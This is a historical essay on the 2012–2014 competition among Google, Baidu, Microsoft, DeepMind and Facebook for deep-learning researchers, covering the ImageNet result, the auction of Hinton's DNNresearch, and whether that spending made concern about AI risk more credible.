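# The bidding for deep-learning researchers in 2013–2014 and the credibility of AI risk

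## Deep learning and AI risk at the end of 2012

Between December 2012 and May 2014, a few large technology companies competed for a very small group of researchers skilled in deep learning. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in raw data such as images or sound. Google bought a three-person company from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and then bought DeepMind, a London start-up. Facebook opened a research laboratory under Yann LeCun of New York University, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford.

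Over the same years, concern about AI risk spread beyond a few small institutes, and by 2015 eminent physicists, company founders and major newspapers were discussing it. AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, even extinction. Spending on deep-learning researchers may have helped cause the change, since a company that pays heavily for a technology shows that it expects it to work. But research results, books and private conversations could also have caused it, and any comparison has to start from the situation before the first purchase.

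### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, which sets how much that input counts, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, x), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Artificial networks only loosely resemble the brain. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* explains that they rest on general mathematical principles that let them learn from examples, and do not copy the workings of real neurons.

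In *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, the journalist Roger Parloff (2016) relays an example Hinton gave him of a network that recognises birds. Pixels go in at the bottom, and units in the first layer respond to small edges, dark on one side and bright on the other. Units in the next layer respond to corners where two edges meet, such as the angle of a beak. Higher up, a unit may respond to a ring of edges that could be a head, and at the top one unit responds to beaks near heads, and so to birds. The network learns these detectors in training, without a programmer writing them.

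Training starts from random weights. The program feeds the network an image with a known label and measures the error in the output. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the error. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L the error and ε the size of the step. The program goes through the whole collection of images this way many times.

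Researchers had all of this in the 1980s, but the results disappointed them because networks with many layers were very hard to train. They had too little data and computing power. A network with millions of weights can memorise a small set of pictures and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. In 2007 the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li began to assemble ImageNet, a free collection that grew to about 15 million labelled photographs. Earlier collections had held tens of thousands. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, do many identical calculations at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Parloff puts their advantage over ordinary processors at 20 to 50 times for this work.

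### The 2012 ImageNet result

From 2010 ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest in which entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and then labelled 150,000 new ones. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among a program's five guesses. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Both winners relied on features experts had designed by hand, such as summaries of local edges and textures, and used learning only in a last step that sorted the summaries into categories.

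*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the 2012 winner, a network of eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights that learned everything from raw pixels. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole image and so needed far fewer weights than a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. To limit overfitting, the team trained on shifted crops and mirror images of each photograph, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can depend on particular others.

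Trained only on the contest's data, the network had a top-5 error of 16.4%, which was 9.8 percentage points lower than the 26.2% of the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. People usually compare the runner-up's result with the 15.3% error of a variant that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so hand-designed methods were no longer improving much on this task.

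The result mattered to specialists for more than its score, because a general learning procedure had beaten systems designed by hand. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers had believed a vision system must be designed by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. The field's leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that neural networks "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". Experiments in the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also suggested that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", which a rich company could read as a plan.

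No team entered a deep-learning system in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, and only one did in 2012, but by 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The organisers call 2012 a turning point. The lowest error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, then almost halved in 2014.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-directed an AI laboratory in Lugano, disputes the usual account. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* he points out that convolutional networks running on GPUs had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, with half the error rate of the human participants, and that nobody could fairly call the method abandoned before ImageNet. He has a good case on priority, but priority matters less for what followed than when most vision researchers changed their minds. The behaviour of the ImageNet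 entrants shows that this happened after October 2012, when Li announced the result at a workshop in Florence.

The general public had first heard of deep learning a few months earlier, through news of a Google network that had learned to detect cats. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. Although the frames had no labels, one unit learned to respond to human faces, and others to human bodies and the faces of cats. The face unit told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. When the team presented the work in June 2012, the New York Times ran a long story about it, Markoff's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012),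 which spread widely online. Ng, who led the project with Jeff Dean of Google, told the Times that it would be fantastic if running current algorithms at larger scale were all that was needed, but his gut feeling was that the right algorithm was still missing.

On 23 November, Markoff returned to the subject in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (2012). He described startling gains in vision, speech recognition and drug discovery, and quoted LeCun, who called such a jump in accuracy "very rare indeed". The danger he raised was that robots would take over human work. IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, proudly noted in *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) that the story ran on the front page. LeCun, Hinton and Ng had together organised the institute's summer school on deep learning that year. Within two years, LeCun would work for Facebook, Hinton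 for Google and Ng for Baidu.

### AI risk before the purchases

Two days after that front page, the University of Cambridge announced plans for a centre that would study, among other things, whether AI might end the human species.

The idea dated from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and friend of Alan Turing, argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human ability far behind. Few people had worked on the question professionally since. In 2012 the main organisations were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Singularity Institute in California, which soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a warning about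 AI in May 2014, they named only four "small non-profit institutes" that did serious work on it, one of which had not existed in 2012.

The third was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded by Huw Price, a professor of philosophy; Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype. They meant to cover biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change besides AI, and Rees himself wrote more about biological dangers than about machines. In its announcement, the University of Cambridge argued that brains prove matter can think and that computing power keeps doubling, so machines may well match the brain's complexity one day. In this account, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do) might then write its own successors, and it could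 endanger people without hating them. Price compared this to the situation of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control the environment and arrange it to suit themselves. The university cited Moore's law, financial trading and face recognition as evidence of progress. It did not mention deep learning or the contest result that Li had announced the month before.

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recounts how he came to the subject after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that Tallinn had his feet "so firmly on the ground in the software business". The rest of the essay is a philosophical argument that biology fixed the level of human intelligence by accident, that this level explains human success, and that technology may soon get round the biological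 limits. Price mentions no experiments or corporate purchases. He adds that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day.

The launch drew heavy press coverage. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) told readers that the centre would, believe it or not, study robots taking over the world. On LessWrong, a web forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, the thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) records 119 outlets on Google News within two days. One member checked 16 of the stories and found that 11 mentioned the Terminator films and eight carried a picture from them. Only New Scientist's story had no film references. The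 sample is small and comes from people with a stake in the subject, but the BBC's page is consistent with it.

In the same thread, a project manager from the Oxford institute described the coverage as a deliberate "media splash" and said the centre had no staff yet. About nine months later, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* confirmed that the founders had publicised the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn was providing seed money to get it started. By then Hawking had joined the advisory board.

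In November 2012 AI risk briefly had plenty of salience but rather little credibility. Salience is how much attention a question gets, regardless of how many people accept a given answer to it. Credibility is whether people treat a claim as worth serious examination, even if they doubt it. In Hui's *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), an Associated Press report, Price said the idea "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community".

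"Elites" here means people whose views influence funding, policy or press coverage: executives, investors, eminent scientists, editors and officials. Rees, Tallinn and Hawking already belonged to that group. Some elite concern therefore came before DeepMind's sale, and Rees's and Tallinn's came before any of the purchases. The question is how that concern spread to other elites.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

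The spending explanation is that corporate money made AI risk credible because people who could not judge the research could see what Google was willing to pay for it. The results explanation is that particular technical achievements, such as the ImageNet win, changed expert opinion about what machines would soon do. The argument explanation is that books and essays persuaded people, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The access explanation is that private contact with laboratories, through investment or friendship, let a few people see or hear things that the public could not.

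Each of them leads one to expect something different of the people who became concerned.

| Explanation | Who | When | What they would cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | People who follow business news, including many with no technical training | Soon after a purchase became public | Prices, hiring, the names of the buyers |
| Results | Researchers first, then people who listen to them | Soon after a striking result, whether or not anyone bought anything | Error rates, demonstrations, tasks newly solved |
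| Argument | Readers of the literature, in any profession | After a book or essay reached them, with no tie to events in industry | Bostrom, Good, the reasoning itself |
| Access | Investors, advisers and friends of laboratory founders | Before the public, at scattered dates | Conversations and private demonstrations, often vaguely |

The rows overlap. Hinton's company went to auction within weeks of the Florence workshop, so dates alone can hardly separate the effect of spending from that of results, and we have to rely more on the reasons people gave. Those are imperfect evidence too. People may cite a book because it sounds better than a rumour, and someone with inside knowledge may not be free to cite it. Early investors in a laboratory are even harder to classify, because they have money in the company, see its results first and can call its founders.

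## The auction of Hinton's company, December 2012 to March 2013

The first purchase began as a job offer from Baidu. In the autumn of 2012, days after Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever published their ImageNet paper, Kai Yu, a deep-learning researcher at Baidu, emailed Hinton. Yu had already told his superiors to recruit Hinton as quickly as possible. The journalist Cade Metz (2021) gives the fullest account of what followed in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, an extract from his book *Genius Makers*. Yu put Hinton in touch with a Baidu vice-president, who promptly offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton and the two students. Decode (2021), in *AI教父Hinton差点成为中国打工人*, an article for the Chinese technology site PingWest, puts the term at three years and adds that Baidu's chief scientist had left in September and that the company's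 head, Robin Li, arranged the approach himself.

Hinton may have named a far smaller sum at first. Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*, which draws on Metz's book, says he told Yu $1 million would be enough, and Li readily agreed. Yu later regretted answering so fast, because he thought it had shown Hinton how much companies might pay. Hu (2025), in slides for a lecture at Sichuan University, also says Baidu promised $1 million, and describes it as research funding. Both sums can be right if the first was a research grant and the second a contract for three people.

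Hinton asked Baidu whether he could hear other offers before accepting, and Baidu agreed. Two of its American rivals were already calling his office. His students urged him on, and he formed a company called DNNresearch, after "deep neural networks", and asked a Toronto lawyer how to get the best price for a business with three employees and no products. The lawyer said Hinton could either hire a professional negotiator, who might anger the buyers, or hold an auction. Hinton chose the auction and held it during NIPS, the yearly machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which met that December in two casino hotels near Lake Tahoe.

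### The bidding

Four companies took part: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis had co-founded two years earlier. Hinton had already worked with at least two of them. According to Decode, Li Deng of Microsoft had brought him in as a consultant on speech recognition in 2009, and Deng later bid on Microsoft's behalf in the auction. Hinton had also spent part of the summer of 2012 at Google, classed as an intern at age 64 because of the company's hiring rules. Before the bidding, Alan Eustace, Google's head of engineering, and Jeff Dean had dinner with the three founders at the top of Harrah's hotel. They mainly wanted to assess Krizhevsky and Sutskever, whom they had never met.

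Hinton ran the sale by email from his hotel room and did not tell any bidder who the others were. Each bid had to exceed the last by at least $1 million, and the auction would end if no one topped the latest bid within an hour of its time stamp. Each day Hinton set a time for the next round. He received the bids through Gmail, and Microsoft took part despite worrying that Google, which runs Gmail, could in principle read its rival's offers.

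Coinlive gives the opening price as $12 million. The figure is plausible because Baidu had already offered that much, but the same account gets the room number wrong and says the bidding took a few hours, when it took several days. Metz describes the later stages in detail.

| Price | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early bids | DeepMind, which offered its own shares instead of cash, soon dropped out |
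| $15 million to $20 million | Microsoft dropped out, then came back |
| About $22 million | Hinton paused the auction to talk to one bidder; half an hour after that Microsoft left for good |
| $24 million | An executive in Beijing took over Baidu's bidding from Yu |
| $35 million to $40 million | Hinton cut the countdown from an hour to 30 minutes |
| $44 million | Hinton suspended the bidding near midnight, and ended it the next day |

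The bidders usually waited until a minute or two before the deadline, so the auction moved slowly. If the price did start at $12 million and every raise was the minimum, it took 32 raises to reach $44 million.

The price in this kind of auction normally depends on how much the second-keenest bidder is willing to pay. Microsoft dropped out at about $22 million, so without Baidu, Google could probably have bought the company for roughly that sum. Baidu's bidding doubled the price, and neither company reached its limit. With only two bidders left and the price rising by $1 million at a time, one must have offered $43 million and the other $44 million. Accounts differ on who bid last. Coinlive reports that it was Google, while Decode writes that Baidu bid highest and lost.

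Hinton ended the auction at $44 million because he cared more about where the three of them would work than about getting the most money. When he told Google's team, they thought he was joking. He emailed Baidu to say that the auction was over and that he would forward any further messages to his new employer, which he did not name.

According to Metz, Hinton later admitted that he had wanted to sell to Google all along. Yu had guessed this. Hinton had a back injury that kept him from sitting down, so he could not take commercial flights, and a job with a company in Beijing would have been hard for him. Metz also describes the three founders debating during the auction which company they would rather join, so the choice may have been less settled than Hinton remembered. But if he did favour Google from the start, the other bidders had little chance of winning, and their bids mainly raised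 the price Google paid.

Hinton and Dean talked about the sale again at NeurIPS in 2025. Jacobs (2025), the investor who moderated their conversation, confirms in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* that they told the inside story of the auction, and links to recordings on YouTube and podcast services. TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a written summary of the recording, quotes Hinton on holding the auction upstairs, where "you had to raise by a million", while slot machines rang below. He said the three had formed a company because they wanted acquisition money instead of salary money, since "one's 10 times bigger than the other".

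### Why a company cost more than three salaries

Buying a company mainly to employ its staff is called an acqui-hire. Metz explains it as Hinton did in 2025, saying that Baidu and its rivals were much more likely to pay an enormous sum for a company than for a few university recruits.

Large employers have good reasons to buy a company rather than hire its people individually, though these reasons are not spelled out in accounts of the auction. A salary of several million dollars a year invites comparison with everyone else's pay, while a purchase is a single decision, usually made by people near the top of the company, that leaves the pay scale unchanged. A purchase also brings in the whole team at once, which matters when three people have just built something together that no other group could match. For the sellers, a company was easier to auction than three separate jobs because every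 bidder was bidding for the same thing.

Google paid an average of $14.7 million per person. Coinlive reports that Hinton took 40%, which would be $17.6 million. An equal split of the rest would have given each student $13.2 million. If Baidu's first offer covered three people for three years, it was worth about $1.3 million per person per year. Google's payment, spread over the same period, comes to about $4.9 million, excluding any salaries it then paid them.

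The sale brought in about 3.7 times Baidu's offer, well short of Hinton's factor of ten. We can't credit the whole increase to the acqui-hire, because Baidu made its offer before it faced any competing bids. Competition would have pushed up three salaries too, though probably not this far.

Most later accounts take the $44 million figure from Metz. Hu agrees that the bidding stopped at $44 million but says Google paid $50 million in March 2013, and the slides do not explain the difference. Either sum is very large for a firm that was weeks old when the bidding began. Decode mentions a joke that Google had spent tens of millions of dollars on a few academic papers.

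### What the public knew in March 2013

The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013, three months after the auction, in a press release titled *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The university named the founders and said Google had bought the company for its research on deep neural networks. It also said Hinton's work would affect speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding.

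News reports added little. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), published the following day, noted that Google did not disclose the price. The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) also gave no financial details, but predicted better image and voice search. VatorNews (2013) came closest to what had happened, concluding that the deal was probably an acqui-hire because the company was only months old and its website showed no products. Google confirmed to VatorNews that the three founders would join it, but declined to say more.

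One sum did appear in the coverage. ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian trade site, reported that Google had recently given Hinton's research group $600,000, a gift announced separately from the acquisition. Google paid more than 70 times as much for DNNresearch, so a reader who used the gift to judge how much Google valued deep learning would have greatly underestimated it.

The bidders' identities were kept more secret than the price. After the conference, Yu and Deng flew to Beijing on the same plane and spent hours at the back of the cabin talking about deep learning. Each had taken part in the auction for his employer, but neither was sure which other companies had bid, and both felt they could not talk about it. When someone asked Hinton in 2017 to name the bidders, he replied, "I signed contracts saying I would never reveal who we talked to." He listed contracts with Microsoft, Baidu and Google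 but declined to mention DeepMind. Metz writes that some participants did not have the full list of bidders until he published it in March 2021.

The question Hinton was asked in 2017 shows that at least one outsider had heard of competing bids by then. Rumours may have spread through the industry earlier, since four companies and their lawyers knew about the bidding. But in the week Metz's book came out, Decode still presented the details as a story few people knew.

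The press had no price or contest to write about, so it treated the sale as product news. Wired headlined its story "Google Hires Brains that Helped Supercharge Machine Learning". The University of Washington's summary of the story, *Wired*, shows that it quoted the computer scientist Ed Lazowska on what deep learning had done for speech and translation. The gadget site PhoneArena mentioned dangerous machines in *Google purchases neural network startup to make Skynet smarter*, but only as a joke about the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films. Press coverage of Cambridge's new centre had used pictures from the same films four months earlier, so in this small corner of the press at least, AI risk had gained no credibility from Google's purchase. In a later article, *Twitter buys Whetlab artificial intelligence and machine learning startup*, the University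 of Toronto recalled that the sale of DNNresearch had made headlines around the world, but that features about Hinton's work had only recently begun to appear.

### Whom the auction could influence

The auction gave the bidding companies information that nobody else had. Baidu's managers learned that at least one competitor would pay more than $40 million for three deep-learning researchers. Yu believed this helped them see how important the field would become. According to Coinlive, Baidu announced a deep-learning institute at its annual meeting in January 2013, two months before the public heard of Google's purchase. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that Li took charge of the institute himself.

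The timing fits Yu's view, but Baidu was already moving in that direction. It had hired Yu in April 2012, begun to buy graphics processors in bulk the same year, and made a serious offer of $12 million before there was any auction. Yu also had an interest in believing that the lost auction had done some good. The bidding probably sped up and expanded plans that Baidu already had. At Google, Eustace later said of Hinton's idea, "It changed the way that I looked at technology" (Metz, 2021). He was talking about deep learning, which he had been able to judge for himself, and the price had little to do with his change of view.

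In this case, the research results therefore came before the bidding. Yu wrote to Hinton because of the ImageNet paper, and the bidders sent people who could understand it. None of these people needed to see another company bid to know that the method worked, although their superiors may have learned from a competitor's bids how urgent the matter was.

People outside these companies never saw the price, so the auction could not have directly prompted the physicists and executives who began publishing warnings in 2014, except any who had heard about it privately. DeepMind's founders had bid, so they were among the few who could have told others about it.

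Outsiders showed little alarm in March 2013, as expected if the spending explanation is right, but this is weak evidence for it. The ImageNet result had been public for five months and had not alarmed them either, so the results explanation must also allow for a delay.

Outsiders could see that Google had hired a well-known professor and two of his students, and the hiring looked more important as other companies made similar moves. When Ng joined Baidu in May 2014, Huanqiu's report compared his move with Google's hiring of Hinton and Facebook's of LeCun, and described a three-way contest in which each company now had one of the field's leaders. The $44 million price was still secret, and the comparison was based only on the three names.

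## Facebook, Baidu and the price of researchers, September 2013 to May 2014

Facebook did not bid for Hinton's company and had no deep-learning group until September 2013. By the following May, it had a laboratory under LeCun, Baidu had hired Ng, and newspapers were writing about an arms race. Both companies recruited openly, so outsiders could follow this part of the competition as it happened, though they mostly learned who had been hired. Facebook gave no figures, and only a single large sum was reported for Baidu's plans.

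### Facebook's laboratory

Facebook called the eight-member September group the AI team. Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), which first ran in MIT Technology Review, describes the group's planned work. An average user could have seen about 1,500 updates, and Facebook's existing software cut these to the 30 to 60 it rated most important. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, thought deep learning could improve this selection and help people organise their photographs. Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager, said the group would also do more general research and make it public.

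LeCun told Ball, who interviewed him for New York University (NYU), that Facebook first called him and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, for advice on getting into the field. When Facebook asked whether he would join, LeCun replied that he saw himself as an academic, that he could not pursue some of his work, such as robotics, in industry, and that he would not leave New York. He suggested other people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then telephoned him and got the same answer. They agreed only after LeCun visited California, where Zuckerberg accepted that LeCun would stay in New York and keep a part-time post at NYU.

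LeCun described a third condition, that Facebook make the laboratory's research public, about 12 years later in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a Financial Times interview by Heikkilä. He had not mentioned this to Ball, but the two accounts are compatible. Facebook probably gave up little by agreeing, since Narayanan had already promised open research in September. The promise mattered more to LeCun, because scientists build their reputations on published work, so a laboratory that published could recruit people who would otherwise have stayed in universities.

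Facebook put the New York office at 770 Broadway, up the street from LeCun's department. He gave up the directorship of NYU's Center for Data Science but kept his students and some teaching. By August 2015 he was working at the university only one day a week, according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015). He stayed with the company until late 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered reports that he was leaving.

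Facebook announced the laboratory on Monday 9 December 2013, during NIPS at Lake Tahoe, where Hinton had held his auction a year earlier. Zuckerberg had hosted a reception for leading researchers the night before. In a post that Drobnis (2013) reprinted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence". The laboratory would have sites in New York, London and Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, according to the news agency AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). Rob Fergus, a computer-vision researcher and colleague of LeCun's at NYU, joined too. Facebook had already hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who co-wrote Google's cat paper. By August 2015 the laboratory, now known as Facebook AI Research or FAIR, had 50 researchers in New York,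 California and Paris, and planned to reach 100.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, writing in The Conversation that week, called the laboratory Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of Hinton's company. He thought Facebook had spread its sites across the world so that leading researchers would hardly have to move. The timing fits his reading, but Facebook also had its own reason to want the laboratory. Elliot Turner, whose company rented out deep-learning software, told MIT Technology Review in September that new techniques for understanding images or text had typically improved results by a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was bringing gains of 30% or more in vision and speech. Turner was selling the technology, but the ImageNet results supported his claim, and Facebook, which had hundreds of millions of users' photographs to sort, could have acted on them even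 if Google had not bought Hinton's company.

### Zuckerberg at the conference

Zuckerberg also answered questions for half an hour at the conference's deep-learning workshop. So many people came that a neighbouring workshop paused to make room for the overflow. Two attendees, Feldman and Rubinsteyn, complained in their blog post *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013) of armed guards at the door, rumours of secret acquisitions, and more talk of getting rich than they had heard at any academic conference. They objected that Zuckerberg was on stage because of his position, while other speakers had earned their places through research.

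Conference organisers replied in the comments that they had learned of the visit only a day or two before the conference began, that the workshop's own organisers had invited him, and that the session had directly affected two of the 35 workshops. Their corrections weaken the charge that Facebook had bought a place on the programme, but they don't contradict the description of the mood, and one organiser conceded that the visit had been disruptive.

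Feldman and Rubinsteyn report that audience members asked Zuckerberg polite versions of a question about the risks of one company holding so much data about so many people, which they felt he dodged. They mention no questions about machines escaping human control, although the room was full of people who built neural networks and the new laboratory's stated goal was major advances in AI.

### Baidu's hiring of Ng

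Baidu had been using deep learning in its products for more than a year before it hired Ng. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) reports that Baidu added the method to voice search in November 2012, four months after Kai Yu opened his laboratory in Beijing, and that speech-recognition errors fell by a quarter. Baidu did not announce its deep-learning institute until January 2013, so Yu's team had probably worked for some months before it took that name. Deep learning also cut errors in reading printed text from photographs by almost a third. Another of Yu's networks learned which features of an advertisement made people click on it, and this let Baidu charge more. In April 2014 Robin Li told investors that this had helped raise the quarter's revenue and profit.

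Baidu had more trouble recruiting outside China. It opened a small laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2013, but Yong Liu, who worked there briefly, found that all of the roughly 30 senior engineers and scientists were Chinese. He thought this defeated the purpose of an office meant to attract the best people from anywhere, and the company's leaders admitted he had a point. Yu urged Ng, a friend of his, to join. American researchers knew Ng well from Stanford and Google, and he had co-founded Coursera, an online education company.

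On 16 May 2014 Baidu named Ng its chief scientist at the opening of a research and development centre in Sunnyvale, California (Baidu, 2014). He took charge of a new AI laboratory in Silicon Valley and two laboratories in Beijing, one for deep learning and one for analysing very large data sets. Ng went on leave from Stanford and remained Coursera's chairman.

Baidu's press release did not mention money, but Time soon reported that the company would invest $300 million in the centre and employ 200 people there. The San Jose Mercury News also reported $300 million in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014), but said the centre would employ up to 200 people. In August MIT Technology Review added that the money would cover five years and pay for both the laboratory and a development office on the same floor. Ng planned to hire 70 researchers and computer engineers for the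 laboratory by the end of 2015.

Baidu's $300 million over five years came to $60 million a year, or $300,000 a year for each of 200 people if every post was filled from the start. That money may also have had to cover premises and computers. Google had paid nearly 50 times as much per person for Hinton's company, though in a single payment. Baidu's plan was therefore closer to the budget of a well-funded engineering office with a few very expensive people. Newspaper readers, who did not know about Hinton's $44 million, would still have taken the $300 million as a sign of how much one scientist and his field were worth.

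Ng soon attracted others to Baidu. Adam Coates, a postdoctoral researcher in his Stanford laboratory, came with him to run the Silicon Valley AI Lab. In 2013 Coates had led a team that roughly matched Google's cat-detecting network with $20,000 of ordinary graphics chips, a fiftieth of the original cost. Bryan Catanzaro, a graphics-chip designer, came from Nvidia's research staff. At a party Baidu gave for machine-learning researchers in Beijing in June 2014, some foreign guests said they had begun to pay close attention to the company only when Ng joined.

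### How many experts there were and what they cost

In January 2014 Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students, and he thought about a dozen of the 50 worked at DeepMind (*Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, MIT Technology Review, 2014). A month earlier Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, had told the magazine that his company employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning, the wider field that includes deep learning. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Businessweek that Microsoft had gone from four full-time deep-learning experts to 70 in three years and would have hired more if it could have found them (*The Race to Buy the Human Brains Behind Deep Learning Machines*, 2014, as quoted on a blog).

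These are all insiders' guesses, and they are inconsistent. Lee counted more experts at Microsoft alone than Bengio counted in total. Bengio probably meant people who could lead original research, while Lee seems to have included everyone who worked on the method full time. Norvig's upper limit is ten times his lower one, so his estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. But the estimates all indicate that companies wanted more skilled people than they could find.

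The evidence on pay is even weaker. Lee said that in 2013 a top deep-learning expert had cost about as much as "a top NFL quarterback prospect", a young player about to enter America's professional football league in its best-paid position. MIT Technology Review restated this as a seven-figure salary. But Lee had spoken of cost, which could include signing payments or the price of buying a start-up, and he named no sum. Bengio said industry paid ten times what his university paid him. Both knew something about the market, since Lee was hiring in it and Bengio could have taken a job in industry, but neither published figures that others could check.

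Higher pay could not quickly produce more experts. A doctorate usually takes about five years, and students learn much of the craft from a supervisor, including how to choose the size of the training step and recognise when a network has stopped learning. Few supervisors were available because most of the field had neglected neural networks for years. The number of experts in 2013 therefore depended largely on how many students had chosen an unfashionable subject around 2008. Bengio planned to expand his group from four graduate students to 15 in 2014, but most of the new students would not finish until near the end of the decade. Professors who left for companies also had less time to train students.

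When the number of experts is fixed, a higher offer only moves an expert from one employer to another. A company with a billion users can afford to bid very high because it can apply a single improvement to all of them. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from advertising, and a small team improves its predictions of what people will click enough to raise revenue by 1%. That adds $100 million a year, so the company could pay each member of the team several million dollars and still make a large profit from their work.

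This matters for the spending explanation because high prices aren't evidence of how powerful a buyer expected AI to become. A company that expected machines to match human intelligence within 20 years would have bid for these researchers, but so would one that only wanted better photo search. Outsiders could reasonably conclude from the prices that deep learning worked and that skilled people were scarce. They needed another source for the belief that deep learning might lead to AGI, or that AGI would be dangerous.

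The supply of competent practitioners was more flexible than the supply of leaders. Microsoft could hardly have hired 66 people from a pool of 50, so it must have recruited from neighbouring fields or retrained existing staff. This probably explains how laboratories grew so quickly while their directors complained of shortages.

Pay was only part of what the companies offered. Norvig credited Google's recruiting success to its computers and the number of jobs it could offer, and added that it had a copy of the Web for anyone who wanted one. Google had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Professors who moved could lead teams of engineers instead of students and no longer depended on research grants. A researcher who believed, as the ImageNet winners did, that larger networks and more data would keep improving results would expect to fall behind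 at a university, even one that paid well.

### The effect on universities

Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, who chaired the 2013 conference with Zoubin Ghahramani, listed gains and losses in *The Role of Corporate Involvement at NIPS* (2013). His students found good jobs at higher salaries than his own, and companies gave research grants with few conditions and paid a good part of the conference's costs. But he worried about results that nobody else could check. Zuckerberg had announced that Facebook had built the best face-recognition system ever in just under three months, and Welling did not know whether outsiders would get to see the network or the data behind it. He also complained that grant reviewers kept asking why they should fund work that Google could do with far more resources, which he called the Google question.

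Welling also wondered whether the best students should be improving ad placement when they might have helped cure diseases. He accepted that the choice was theirs, and he had found Zuckerberg's visit "super exciting". Braun (2013), in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, shared some of the excitement. He had attended the conference since 2001 and recalled that industrial laboratories such as AT&T's had always taken part, but he thought the arrival of one of Silicon Valley's most influential people crossed a threshold. He added that even Zalando, an online fashion retailer in Berlin, had hired practically a whole year's new doctoral graduates from his laboratory.

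Of the three scientists whom MIT Technology Review considered the originators of deep learning, only Bengio stayed at his university full time. "I just didn't think earning 10 times more will make me happier," he told the magazine. He wanted to choose his own problems and work towards long-term goals. Companies had nevertheless begun to give his laboratory grants because, he said, they realised they would soon run out of people to recruit.

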